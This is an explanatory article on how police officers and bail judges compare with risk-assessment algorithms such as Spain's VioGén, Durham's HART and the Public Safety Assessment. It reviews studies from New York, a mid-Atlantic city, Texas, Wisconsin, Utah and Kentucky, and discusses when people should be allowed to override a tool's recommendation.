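Separately from its general rating, VioGén flags cases that could become very serious or lethal and sends the judge a notice recommending further assessment. RTVE's *New protocol to assess the risk of gender victims* (2019) covered the introduction of this feature in an earlier revision. In October 2026, about 14,000 active cases had this flag. By November 23, partners or former partners had killed 47 women that year, 13 of whom had made earlier complaints. Even if all 13 had been flagged, that would be about one death for every 1,080 flagged cases. A forecast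 of something this rare will nearly always look like a false alarm, although the flag is also meant to catch serious violence that does not kill, and protection may have prevented some deaths.

The notices help only if someone can act on them. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a specialist prosecutor considers VioGén-2 a "good" tool, but that the units meant to assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet.

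### Durham's forest of decision trees

HART's builders trained it on 104,000 histories of people whom Durham police had taken into custody over five years, with two years of follow-up for each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Babuta's *Innocent Until Predicted Guilty?* says the model used 34 variables to forecast one of three outcomes for a newly arrested person. "High risk" meant a serious offence within two years, "moderate" meant a less serious one, and "low" meant none.

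The method is called a random forest. A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether someone is under 25 and then whether police have arrested them in the past year. Each branch ends in a group of past cases, and the tree predicts an outcome based on what those people went on to do. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in its data, so the computer builds many, each from a different random sample of cases and variables. The forecast is the outcome that the largest number of trees predict.

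The builders can also treat some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose a branch ends with 100 past arrests, 10 of which were followed by a serious offence. A tree that treats all mistakes alike will not vote "high" for a new person who lands there. If missing a serious offender counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the 10 cases have a total weight of 100 against 90 for the rest, so the tree votes "high". That vote will be wrong for nine in ten of the people who land on that branch.

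BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reports that HART's designers made it more likely to rate someone medium or high risk, so that police would avoid releasing people who might commit crimes. This protected the public at the expense of some arrested people. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* says police probably charged people rated high risk when they might otherwise have offered them rehabilitation. It also says it is unclear whether anyone told these people that an algorithm had played a part.

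In an early test on past cases that the builders had held back, the model put about 63% of people in the right category. The BBC gives higher figures, 98% for low-risk forecasts and 88% for high-risk ones. These may count only the worst mistakes, such as forecasting low risk for someone who commits a serious offence or high risk for someone who commits no offence. A high-risk forecast for someone who commits a minor offence would then not count as a mistake, although it could have led to a prosecution.

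### The officers' forecasts against the model's

Unlike Spain, Durham recorded its officers' own predictions. Custody officers, who are responsible for people held at a police station, and HART both rated people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. Researchers followed those arrested for two years. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports the preliminary results.

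| Measure | HART | Custody officers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts correct overall | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| People returning for a serious offence whom the forecast had called high risk | 89.8% | 81.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that proved correct | 78.8% | 66.5% |

HART and the officers were nearly equal in overall accuracy. HART looks much better in the other two rows, missing about 10% of the serious offenders where officers missed about 19%. But some of that advantage could come from caution alone, because rating more people high risk and fewer people low risk tends to improve both figures. Judging how much better HART was at distinguishing between higher-risk and lower-risk people would require knowing how many people HART and the officers each rated high risk, and how many of those ratings were wrong.

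A random guess among HART's three categories would be right about a third of the time, so Fair Trials was too harsh in dismissing the 53.8% as no better than flipping a coin. A fairer comparison is with always forecasting the most common outcome. If about half of the people arrested had that outcome, this method would have done nearly as well as the officers or the model.

Geoffrey Barnes, who oversaw the study, concluded that human forecasts were "clearly worth listening to" and that HART should never replace them. He wanted the model to challenge officers when they disagreed with it, and saw its consistency as an advantage because officers weigh the same facts differently. The published figures compare officers alone with the model alone, so they do not show whether officers who had seen a forecast did better than either.

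Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson attributes this to the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. A model built on local arrests goes out of date as policing and offending change. One police force had to pay for HART's upkeep, whereas VioGén is a national system supported by a ministry.

### When an override should go only one way

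There are good reasons for Spain's rule. Underrating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while needlessly raising a rating from low to medium mostly uses up patrol hours. A threat that the form does not cover is also a good reason to raise a rating, whereas an officer's impression that a woman is safe is a much weaker reason to lower one, because she may be hiding what happened. Luz, a woman from southern Spain, told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her risk as low because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her.

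The rule's main drawback is that it can leave other women with less protection. Suppose a unit has enough hours to patrol for 20 women with medium ratings, and its officers raise 10 more women to that level. Unless the unit gets more staff, each woman's share of the patrols falls by a third. The protocol allows this, since it requires only "occasional" patrols at that level and does not say how many. The loss may be worth it if officers choose well, but raising ratings for no good reason takes protection from women whom the software had correctly identified. The rule also burdens the men, as a high rating brings surveillance of someone who may not have been convicted of anything.

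A strict ban on lowering ratings would also waste police time when an officer knows that the danger has passed. The protocol therefore lists circumstances in which police can suspend a case whatever its rating, such as the man's imprisonment or death. They have to record the reason and inform the court. Officers can also end active monitoring on their own judgment if they do not expect another attack, but only when the software has already rated the case low and no court measures are in force.

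Officers in Durham could disagree with HART in either direction. If the force had allowed them only to raise forecasts, they would have added their own caution to a model that already rated too many people high risk. If Durham had wanted a one-way rule, allowing officers only to lower forecasts would have suited HART better, because its forecasts were more often too high than too low. An officer who knew that an arrested person had just found work or stopped drinking could have corrected some of these mistakes. But officers would also have lowered some correct forecasts, and some of the people involved would have committed serious offences, so this would be a poor rule if officers were easily deceived.

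Spain's rule prevents officers from lowering ratings, so they never record when they think a rating is too high, and no one can check how good those judgments are. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the machine's. Spanish police could do that and still let only upward changes take effect. After a few years, the ministry would know how often women were attacked again when officers had rated their risk lower than VioGén had, although the protection those women received would make the results harder to interpret.

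## Bail in two American cities: judges compared with algorithms

Durham's custody officers recorded their forecasts, so researchers could check them two years later. Bail judges only release or detain people, so researchers have to use thousands of those decisions to infer how well a judge predicts. They have done this in two American cities. In New York, they compared judges with an algorithm that was used only in a simulation. In a large mid-Atlantic city, which the researchers do not name, judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it for any reason.

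### A simulation in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 bail decisions that New York City judges made between November 2008 and November 2013. Like Durham's HART, their algorithm combines many decision trees, but it builds them one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. State law required judges to focus on the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the algorithm predicted that risk. In the results, "crime" mostly means missed court dates.

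To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, because New York defendants get a judge almost at random within a given courtroom and shift. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The algorithm picks 20 of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. If fewer of the remaining 70 missed court than of the 70 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges.

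Even the most lenient judges jailed some people. For these people, the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen that was not in the data.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, and the additional people came from every level of predicted risk. If strict judges had simply used a lower risk cut-off, the additional people would have been the next riskiest.

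In the simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The second figure depends more on the researchers' assumptions, because reaching it would mean releasing many people whom judges had jailed.

The judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. A formula that only predicted what the judges would decide also did better than the judges. On average, then, they seem to have made worse decisions when they departed from their own habits.

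### The objection that judges have other aims

A judge who jails a low-risk person on a serious charge may have predicted the risk accurately. The judge may think that a missed court date matters more when the case is serious, or may worry about something other than court dates. An algorithm that prevents more missed court dates could therefore be worse at achieving the judge's aims. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe this problem as omitted payoff bias.

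Kleinberg and his colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges so few legitimate aims, but they also checked other outcomes that judges might care about. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who worked on the study, report that the algorithm also did better than the judges on rearrests, violence and racial disparities. The gains held up when the researchers allowed for judges who favor defendants with jobs or spouses. These checks work well for the aims the researchers thought to measure, but they don't cover a judge who releases a single father because nobody else can look after his children.

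The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that requires much less knowledge of what a judge wants. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied it to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. If a judge predicts the risk of missing court accurately, detains everyone above one cut-off and releases everyone below it, the people detained must be at least as likely to miss court, on average, as the people released. This is true wherever the cut-off is. The test identifies judges whose decisions cannot fit this pattern.

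Suppose lenient judges release 95 of 100 defendants with low predicted risk, and 10 of the 95 miss court. The other five might all have missed court too, so at most 15 of the 100 would miss court if everyone were released. A stricter judge with 100 similar defendants releases 80, and seven of them miss court. At most eight of the 20 she detains, or 40%, would therefore have missed court. But half of the defendants with high predicted risk whom she releases miss court. She is jailing people whose risk is at most 40% and releasing people whose risk is 50%, which no single cut-off can justify. Private information cannot justify it either, because an accurate judge would have used it to put people on the correct side of the cut-off.

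At least five of the 25 judges (20%) failed the test. They reacted too little to differences in risk, as in the original study.

Judges may also apply different cut-offs to different people, for instance by being more lenient with the young. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore repeated the test with cut-offs that could vary by race, by race and age, and by race and whether the charge was a felony. Their conclusion held, so a stricter attitude to felonies does not explain the results. Some unrecorded aims could still explain them. For example, a judge who is reluctant to jail people with family circumstances that make them more likely to miss court could fail the test without misjudging risk.

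The 20% is a minimum. A judge passes the test if any combination of cut-offs and private information, however unlikely, could explain the decisions, so passing does not show that the judge predicts well.

Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well as those judges across a range of views about how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result of replacing every judge is more ambiguous and depends on what policymakers value. On this evidence, New York had a good reason to limit the discretion of some judges, but a weaker reason to limit the discretion of all of them.

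These studies describe the city before 2019, when the state changed the conditions under which judges can set bail. In November of that year, New York introduced a new release tool, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's research center helped to build. It recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants, whereas the tool in use since 2003 had recommended it for 32% and 41%, respectively. Judges did not always follow the new recommendations, and their decisions favored white defendants by three percentage points. The studies' simulated gains assume that judges always follow the algorithm.

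### Measuring overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happens when judges can depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the defendant's risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total.

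The final outcome differed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases: 54% of the people it recommended detaining were released, and 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. The study counts both as overrides, although some of the 12% were in jail only because they could not pay cash bail. A judge who set bail expecting the defendant to pay it may have overridden the tool without meaning to.

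Comparing how often released defendants commit misconduct, which here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends, would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases only the safest few will have a low misconduct rate even if the algorithm would have chosen better. Angelova and colleagues therefore calculate

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate),

where M is the share of released people who commit misconduct. A positive number means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm. In the following hypothetical example, each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants.

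| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 900 | 700 |
| Released people who commit misconduct | 108, or 12% | 77, or 11% |
| The same figure if the algorithm chose whom to release | 117, or 13% | 56, or 8% |
| ΔM | −1 point | +3 points |

Judge B has the lower misconduct rate, but only because B jails three times as many people as Judge A. The algorithm would have reduced misconduct to 8% with that many detentions. Judge A does better than the algorithm.

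The third row is hard to fill in for real judges because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained. Judges released different shares of the defendants below a given score, so the researchers fitted a line relating each judge's release rate to the misconduct rate. They extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score went free. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line did not have to extend far.

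### What the overrides did

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, according to the 2023 working paper. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. When the researchers used a more sophisticated algorithm, of the kind used in the New York study, 95% of judges did worse.

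The judges' other aims do not seem to explain this. The results were similar when the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests alone, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They were also similar for defendants of different races, ages and education levels. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the other judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

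The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. In the sample, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The judges jailed 17% of defendants, and the people they released were apparently a little riskier than the average defendant.

This result is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The margin of error on the 69% runs from about 41% to 97%, and the result depends on a gap of only 1.2 points between 15.9% and an estimate with a standard error of one point. In the raw records, people released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 points more likely to commit misconduct than people released in line with a recommendation. If that gap also applied to the people in jail, releasing everyone would lead to misconduct by about 16.7% of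 defendants, and the judges would have done slightly better than chance. The study's own method deserves more weight, because this calculation ignores any private information the judges used when they detained people. Still, it is safer to say that the typical judge does about as well as chance than to say that the typical judge does worse.

The number of people jailed to prevent each case of misconduct is more useful for policy. Per 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147, so the judges jailed 170 people to prevent about 15 cases, or 11 people for each case. If the algorithm had chosen the 170, it would have prevented about 35 cases, or one for every five people jailed. That is a large improvement, but jailing five people to prevent one arrest or missed court date may still be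 unjustified.

Angelova and colleagues' cost estimates also suggest that the city was jailing too many people. Following the algorithm at the existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save society about $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring a gain of about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, before subtracting the cost of the additional misconduct.

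### What distinguished the better judges

The researchers put judges who were at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm in a weaker group, and all other judges in a stronger group. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and used the recorded facts similarly. Experience, sex, race, political party, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

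The groups differed mainly in how they used private information.

| | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Defendant has no phone number or lives out of state, which predicts little | Much less likely to release | Gave it less weight |
| Report notes a danger such as a threat to others, which does predict misconduct | More likely to release | Less likely to release |
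| Conditions of release | Set cash bail more often | More often required supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim |
| A different defendant on release has just been arrested for serious violence | Release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts | No detectable change |
| Answers to a survey about setting cash bail | Put more weight on demographic factors such as race | Put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and finances |

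Judges' reaction to an unrelated arrest is the clearest example of noise. A different judge had usually released the person arrested, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant. Weaker judges still became stricter, including with low-risk people, and this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

The stronger judges may do better partly because they order supervision or drug treatment more often. If these conditions prevent misconduct, they would lower a judge's misconduct rate even if the judge were no better at predicting who is risky. The study's measure cannot separate this effect from better choices about whom to release. Either would be a good reason to value these judges, but a tool that recommends only release or detention could not replace the supervision or treatment.

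The city also gave its judges little opportunity to learn information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. These results are strong evidence against letting hurried judges override a tool after reading a few more lines about the defendant, but weaker evidence about judges who question the defendant and hear both sides.

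### Formulas that imitate judges

If judges mostly follow simple habits, a formula could reproduce their decisions. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They built small decision trees for each of 21 magistrates, using at most five questions to reach an answer, about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations of release. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21.

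These figures make the magistrates look more predictable than they were. The researchers first excluded the decisions that none of their good trees could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. Magistrates also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. Some of the trees were only slightly more accurate than that.

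The study's evidence of inconsistency is more troubling. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so whether a young defendant went free could depend almost entirely on which of the two was on duty.

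The Texas researchers had no data on what defendants did after release, so they could not tell which magistrate's habits worked best. A tree that copies a bad judge will also decide badly. In the mid-Atlantic city, a formula that copied the weaker judges' usual treatment of the recorded facts would have done better than the judges themselves. Its misconduct rate was about 0.7 points above the algorithm's, while theirs was 3.5 points above it, so departing from habit made their decisions worse. The stronger judges did better than the formula that copied them, which means that their departures from habit improved their decisions.

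Manchanda and colleagues also read the hearing records for a sample of the decisions that no tree could explain. Every one involved an error in the data, a charge outside the county, or a detail that came up at the hearing but was not in the database. An algorithm using the same database would have missed all of these. This is a good reason to have a person check the record and listen to the defendant, even in a court where the algorithm usually predicts better.

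### One rule for unequal judges

The mid-Atlantic city gave all its judges the same freedom to override the algorithm, although most of them used that freedom badly and a few used it well. A rule that limited overrides to suit the weaker judges would waste the skill of the stronger ones.

That waste appears to be small. The average effect of 2.4 points is consistent with the weaker group hearing roughly 78% of cases. If the algorithm's recommendation bound only those judges, misconduct among released defendants would fall by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 if it bound everyone. Letting the stronger judges keep their discretion would therefore reduce misconduct by about another 0.3 points across the system. This rough estimate suggests that a city would get most of the available accuracy from a uniform rule. The errors and missing facts found in Texas are better reasons to let all judges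 keep some discretion.

A court that wanted to treat judges differently would first have to identify the good ones. Judges' performance does persist over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise. But the judges heard only about 610 cases each on average, and the researchers warn that the estimates are generally too imprecise to judge individuals. A court that ranked judges by these estimates would take discretion away from some good judges and leave it with some bad ones. Whether a defendant could ask the judge to depart from the recommendation would also depend on the courtroom.

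Training judges avoids that unfairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching them which facts missing from the score deserve attention, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. They did not test whether weaker judges would learn this.

A one-way rule, letting judges override the tool only to release people, would also apply to everybody in the same way. It would have freed the 12% of people who stayed in jail against the tool's recommendation, roughly 3,800 cases over the period and slightly more than half of all overrides. Total misconduct would have been higher because more people would have been free to commit it. The rule would also have stopped judges from detaining someone who had made a credible threat that the score did not take into account.

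A court could instead limit the reasons for an override. Judges could depart from the recommendation if the record was wrong, or if they could cite a fact that the score omits and that research has linked to misconduct. They could cite a threat to a witness, for example, but not an address in another state. This limit would prevent some of the weaker judges' mistakes without requiring anyone to rank the judges. But judges might decide as before and learn which reasons to write down.

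## Giving judges a risk score: trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers at Harvard and other universities ran trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties. Judges made every decision themselves but received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore compare decisions made with and without a score. The earlier studies didn't allow that comparison, because the New York algorithm ran only in a simulation and every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's recommendation.

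### What the PSA tells a judge

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to build the PSA. Apart from age, its inputs are mostly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights on these inputs seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

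The Decision Making Framework is the local rule that turns the PSA's two risk scores and violence flag into a recommendation. It can also account for a county's resources and its tolerance for misbehavior. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the events in the defendant's record that led to them.

### The trial in Dane County

Court staff in Dane County calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not see which came next, so they could not steer a case into either group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 people's first arrests in the study period, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

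The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, Wisconsin's term for release without cash bail. Some people given cash bail pay it and are released. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

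| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release, judge releases | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommends release, judge requires cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge releases | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge requires it | 149 | 173 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Defendants given cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

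The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw them and 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The PSA hardly changed the share of people given cash bail, but it did change who got it. Among people the tool recommended for cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52%. Among people it recommended for release, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes almost cancelled out, so the total barely reflects the printout's influence on the judge.

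The judge showed little sign of strong automation bias. Even when given the tool's recommendation, the judge released nearly half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behavior. It found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores. The share of women given cash bail fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. The number of women was small enough that chance could explain this. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

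### Did the judge's decisions become more accurate?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a release without cash bail as a false negative if the person then misses court or is arrested again. They count cash bail as a false positive if the person would have attended court and not been arrested again without it. Nobody can count the false positives directly, because we can't observe what people given cash bail would have done without it (the selective labels problem). But random assignment makes it possible to calculate how much giving judges the risk score changed the number of false positives.

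In the 2020 data on new arrests, for example, the judge without the PSA released 748 of every 1,000 defendants, of whom 224 had a new arrest and 524 did not. With the PSA, the judge released 744, of whom 213 had a new arrest and 531 did not. False negatives therefore fell by 11.

The two groups were alike on average, so each should contain the same number of people who would avoid arrest if released. With the PSA, the judge released seven more of these people, so must have given cash bail to seven fewer. This means there were seven fewer false positives with the PSA, although the number without it is unknown.

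That is 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 70 in either direction. With updated outcome data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. Seeing the recommendation also didn't make the judge better at choosing when to override it.

With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. It could also have understated the PSA's influence if the judge applied habits learned from the printouts to cases without one. The analysis assumes this did not happen.

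### Judging a machine that decided no cases

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the PSA alone, but the trial still gives some evidence of how the PSA would have performed. D'Amour (2025), a Google DeepMind researcher, explains why in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Researchers have all of an algorithm's inputs, so they can run it on any past case, but they can't go back and find out how a judge would have decided the same case with different information.

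When the judge and the tool agree, they make the same mistakes. When the tool recommends cash bail but the judge releases the person, researchers can see what happened next in the court's records. They lack this information only for people whom the judge gave cash bail and the tool would have released. They can calculate the best and worst the tool could have done by assuming first that all of these people would have stayed out of trouble, and then that none would have.

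Per 1,000 defendants, the judge, deciding without the PSA, released 207 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. If 20 of them had a new violent arrest, following the tool would have avoided 20 false negatives but added 187 false positives, a net increase of 167 mistakes. The judge also gave cash bail to 94 people whom the tool would have released. Releasing them would have corrected 94 mistakes if none had a new violent arrest, and added 94 if all of them did. The tool would therefore make between 73 and 261 more mistakes than the judge.

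The answer is less clear for a more common outcome. If 70 of the 207 had a new arrest of any kind, the range would run from 27 fewer mistakes to 161 more, so the trial could not show which was better.

Having two groups of cases narrows the range further. Suppose the tool would release 640 of every 1,000 defendants. In the first group, the judge releases 540 of those 640, of whom 90 are arrested again and 450 are not. In the second, the judge releases 570, of whom 85 are arrested again and 485 are not. Since the groups are alike, at least 90 of the 640 would be arrested again if released, and at least 485 would not. That leaves 65 uncertain, compared with 100 using only the first group or 70 using only the second.

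Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the judge for all three outcomes, especially among non-white defendants. There was generally no clear difference in false negatives. For violent arrests, the PSA alone would also have made more mistakes in total.

Whether the judge does better than the PSA alone depends on how much weight each mistake gets. For violent arrests, the judge is clearly preferable if a needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a missed violent arrest. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times. Below those thresholds, the data don't show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

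The result for violence is weaker evidence against the tool than it appears. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, but only about 5% had a new violent arrest, so most of its cash bail recommendations were bound to count as mistakes. Releasing everyone without cash bail would probably have beaten both the tool and the judge on this measure. A court may also require cash bail because someone keeps missing hearings, and under the violence measure that decision is a mistake unless the person would also have been violent.

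The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and prompted it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, and it made more mistakes overall. This is weak evidence about language models in general because Llama 3 is old by 2026 standards, its inputs did not include the police officer's account, and its instructions did not define what level of risk was "too high".

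The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA. For new arrests, the best rule was to show the judge the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This led to about one fewer mistake per 100 cases than never showing it.

### Utah, where judges were harsher than the tool

The Utah trial was about five times larger, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges made the first bail decision online from a written file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up, and the PSA if the defendant was assigned to that group. The trial excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

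In their *Triage Score* paper, Imai and colleagues report that the PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants. When judges did not have the PSA, they gave cash bail to 80% of these defendants (52.7% of all cases received cash bail despite a recommendation for release, and 13.3% were released as recommended). When judges had the PSA, they gave cash bail to 72% (46.1% and 18.0% of all cases, respectively).

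Giving judges the PSA reduced the number of people given cash bail by about eight for every 100 recommended for release, to 72. Among everyone else, the share given cash bail stayed at about 85%. Unlike the judge in Dane County, Utah's judges shifted their decisions toward the tool's recommendations mainly when it recommended leniency.

| Share of all defendants | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
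| Given cash bail by judges without the PSA | 25% | 82% |
| Given cash bail by judges with the PSA | 26% | 76% |
| Not recommended by the tool for release without cash bail | 36% | 35% |

The last row is almost the same in both places, yet judges in Utah required cash bail more than three times as often as the judge in Dane County. Following the tool automatically would have made Dane County harsher and Utah much more lenient.

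The additional leniency in Utah may have led to slightly more new arrests. Without the PSA, about 16.3% of defendants had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.1% with it. Per 1,000 defendants, 53 fewer were given cash bail and eight more had a new arrest. The difference in arrests could easily be due to chance, so the true increase may be zero or about twice as large.

### The triage score

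Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" to show whether cash bail would do any good. The score estimates what would happen under each decision the judge could make. It uses the four groups of defendants described earlier, and the user rates how bad each decision would be for each group.

In a simplified version, the loss is 1 for a new arrest after release without cash bail, *c* for cash bail itself, and *k*, which is between 0 and 1, for a new arrest after cash bail.

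| Group | Cost of release without cash bail | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: no new arrest either way | 0 | *c* |
| Preventable: new arrest only without cash bail | 1 | *c* |
| "Hopeless": new arrest either way | 1 | *c* + *k* |
| Backlash: new arrest only with cash bail | 0 | *c* + *k* |

Using an ordinary risk score amounts to setting *k* at zero, as if an arrest did not matter once the judge had required cash bail. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and there are two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, 40 would have a new arrest if released without cash bail, so releasing the whole group does 40 units of harm. If cash bail would prevent all 40 arrests in the first group, requiring it does only 30 units of harm, so the judge should require it. If it would prevent none in the second group and *k* is 1, requiring it does 30 + 40 = 70 units of harm, so the judge should release them without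 it. Both groups have a risk of 40%, so they would get the same risk score.

The full version adds regret, a further loss when another decision would also have ended without an arrest. This lets a court treat needless bail as worse than bail that prevented a crime. The researchers could estimate the average loss only by adding up the losses for each possible outcome separately. Oddly, this means that correctly releasing a safe defendant also carries some regret, because cash bail would have ended without an arrest too.

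Nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without cash bail, so the researchers compared people who had similar files but got different decisions. This works only if the files contain everything that influenced the judge. The assumption is reasonable in Utah, where the researchers had the same documents as the judges and used software to account for the officers' written statements. It would be much harder to defend in Dane County, where the judge heard from lawyers in person.

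Whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA depended on how heavily the researchers counted cash bail, arrests and regret against a decision. The more heavily they counted cash bail, the stronger the case for the PSA, since judges who saw it required less cash bail. Counting an arrest after cash bail more heavily also generally favored the PSA, but for violent arrests it had the opposite effect when the researchers left out regret. Adding a little regret tended to favor the PSA, but adding more made less difference.

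The researchers also looked for the best simple decision rule under each set of weights for the possible harms. Under some sets, the rule required much less cash bail once missed court dates after cash bail counted as a harm.

Imai and colleagues built a method for evaluating decisions, not a triage score for any particular court, and they let its users choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

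### Kentucky's early gains

A trial can miss changes that take years to appear. Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory statewide in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied what followed. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

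Kentucky did not introduce the tool at random, so other changes may have caused part of the rise or the fall. But the pattern is a reason for caution about the published results from Dane County, which come from roughly the first year of the trial. If judges pay most attention to a tool when it is new, even the small shift in that trial could fade.

### How judges describe using the scores

Interviews give some idea of why judges follow a score in one case and ignore it in the next. In 2022 and 2023, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts that used different tools. They made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) describes judges as using the scores when they helped with pressures of time, law and politics, and setting them aside otherwise.

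Several judges relied on a score most when they had the least time to check it. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that with time to prepare he would look for the reasons behind a high score, but if he had to rush into court without reading the file, he would go straight to the number. This is risky because a judge in a hurry is also the least likely to notice errors in the record behind the score.

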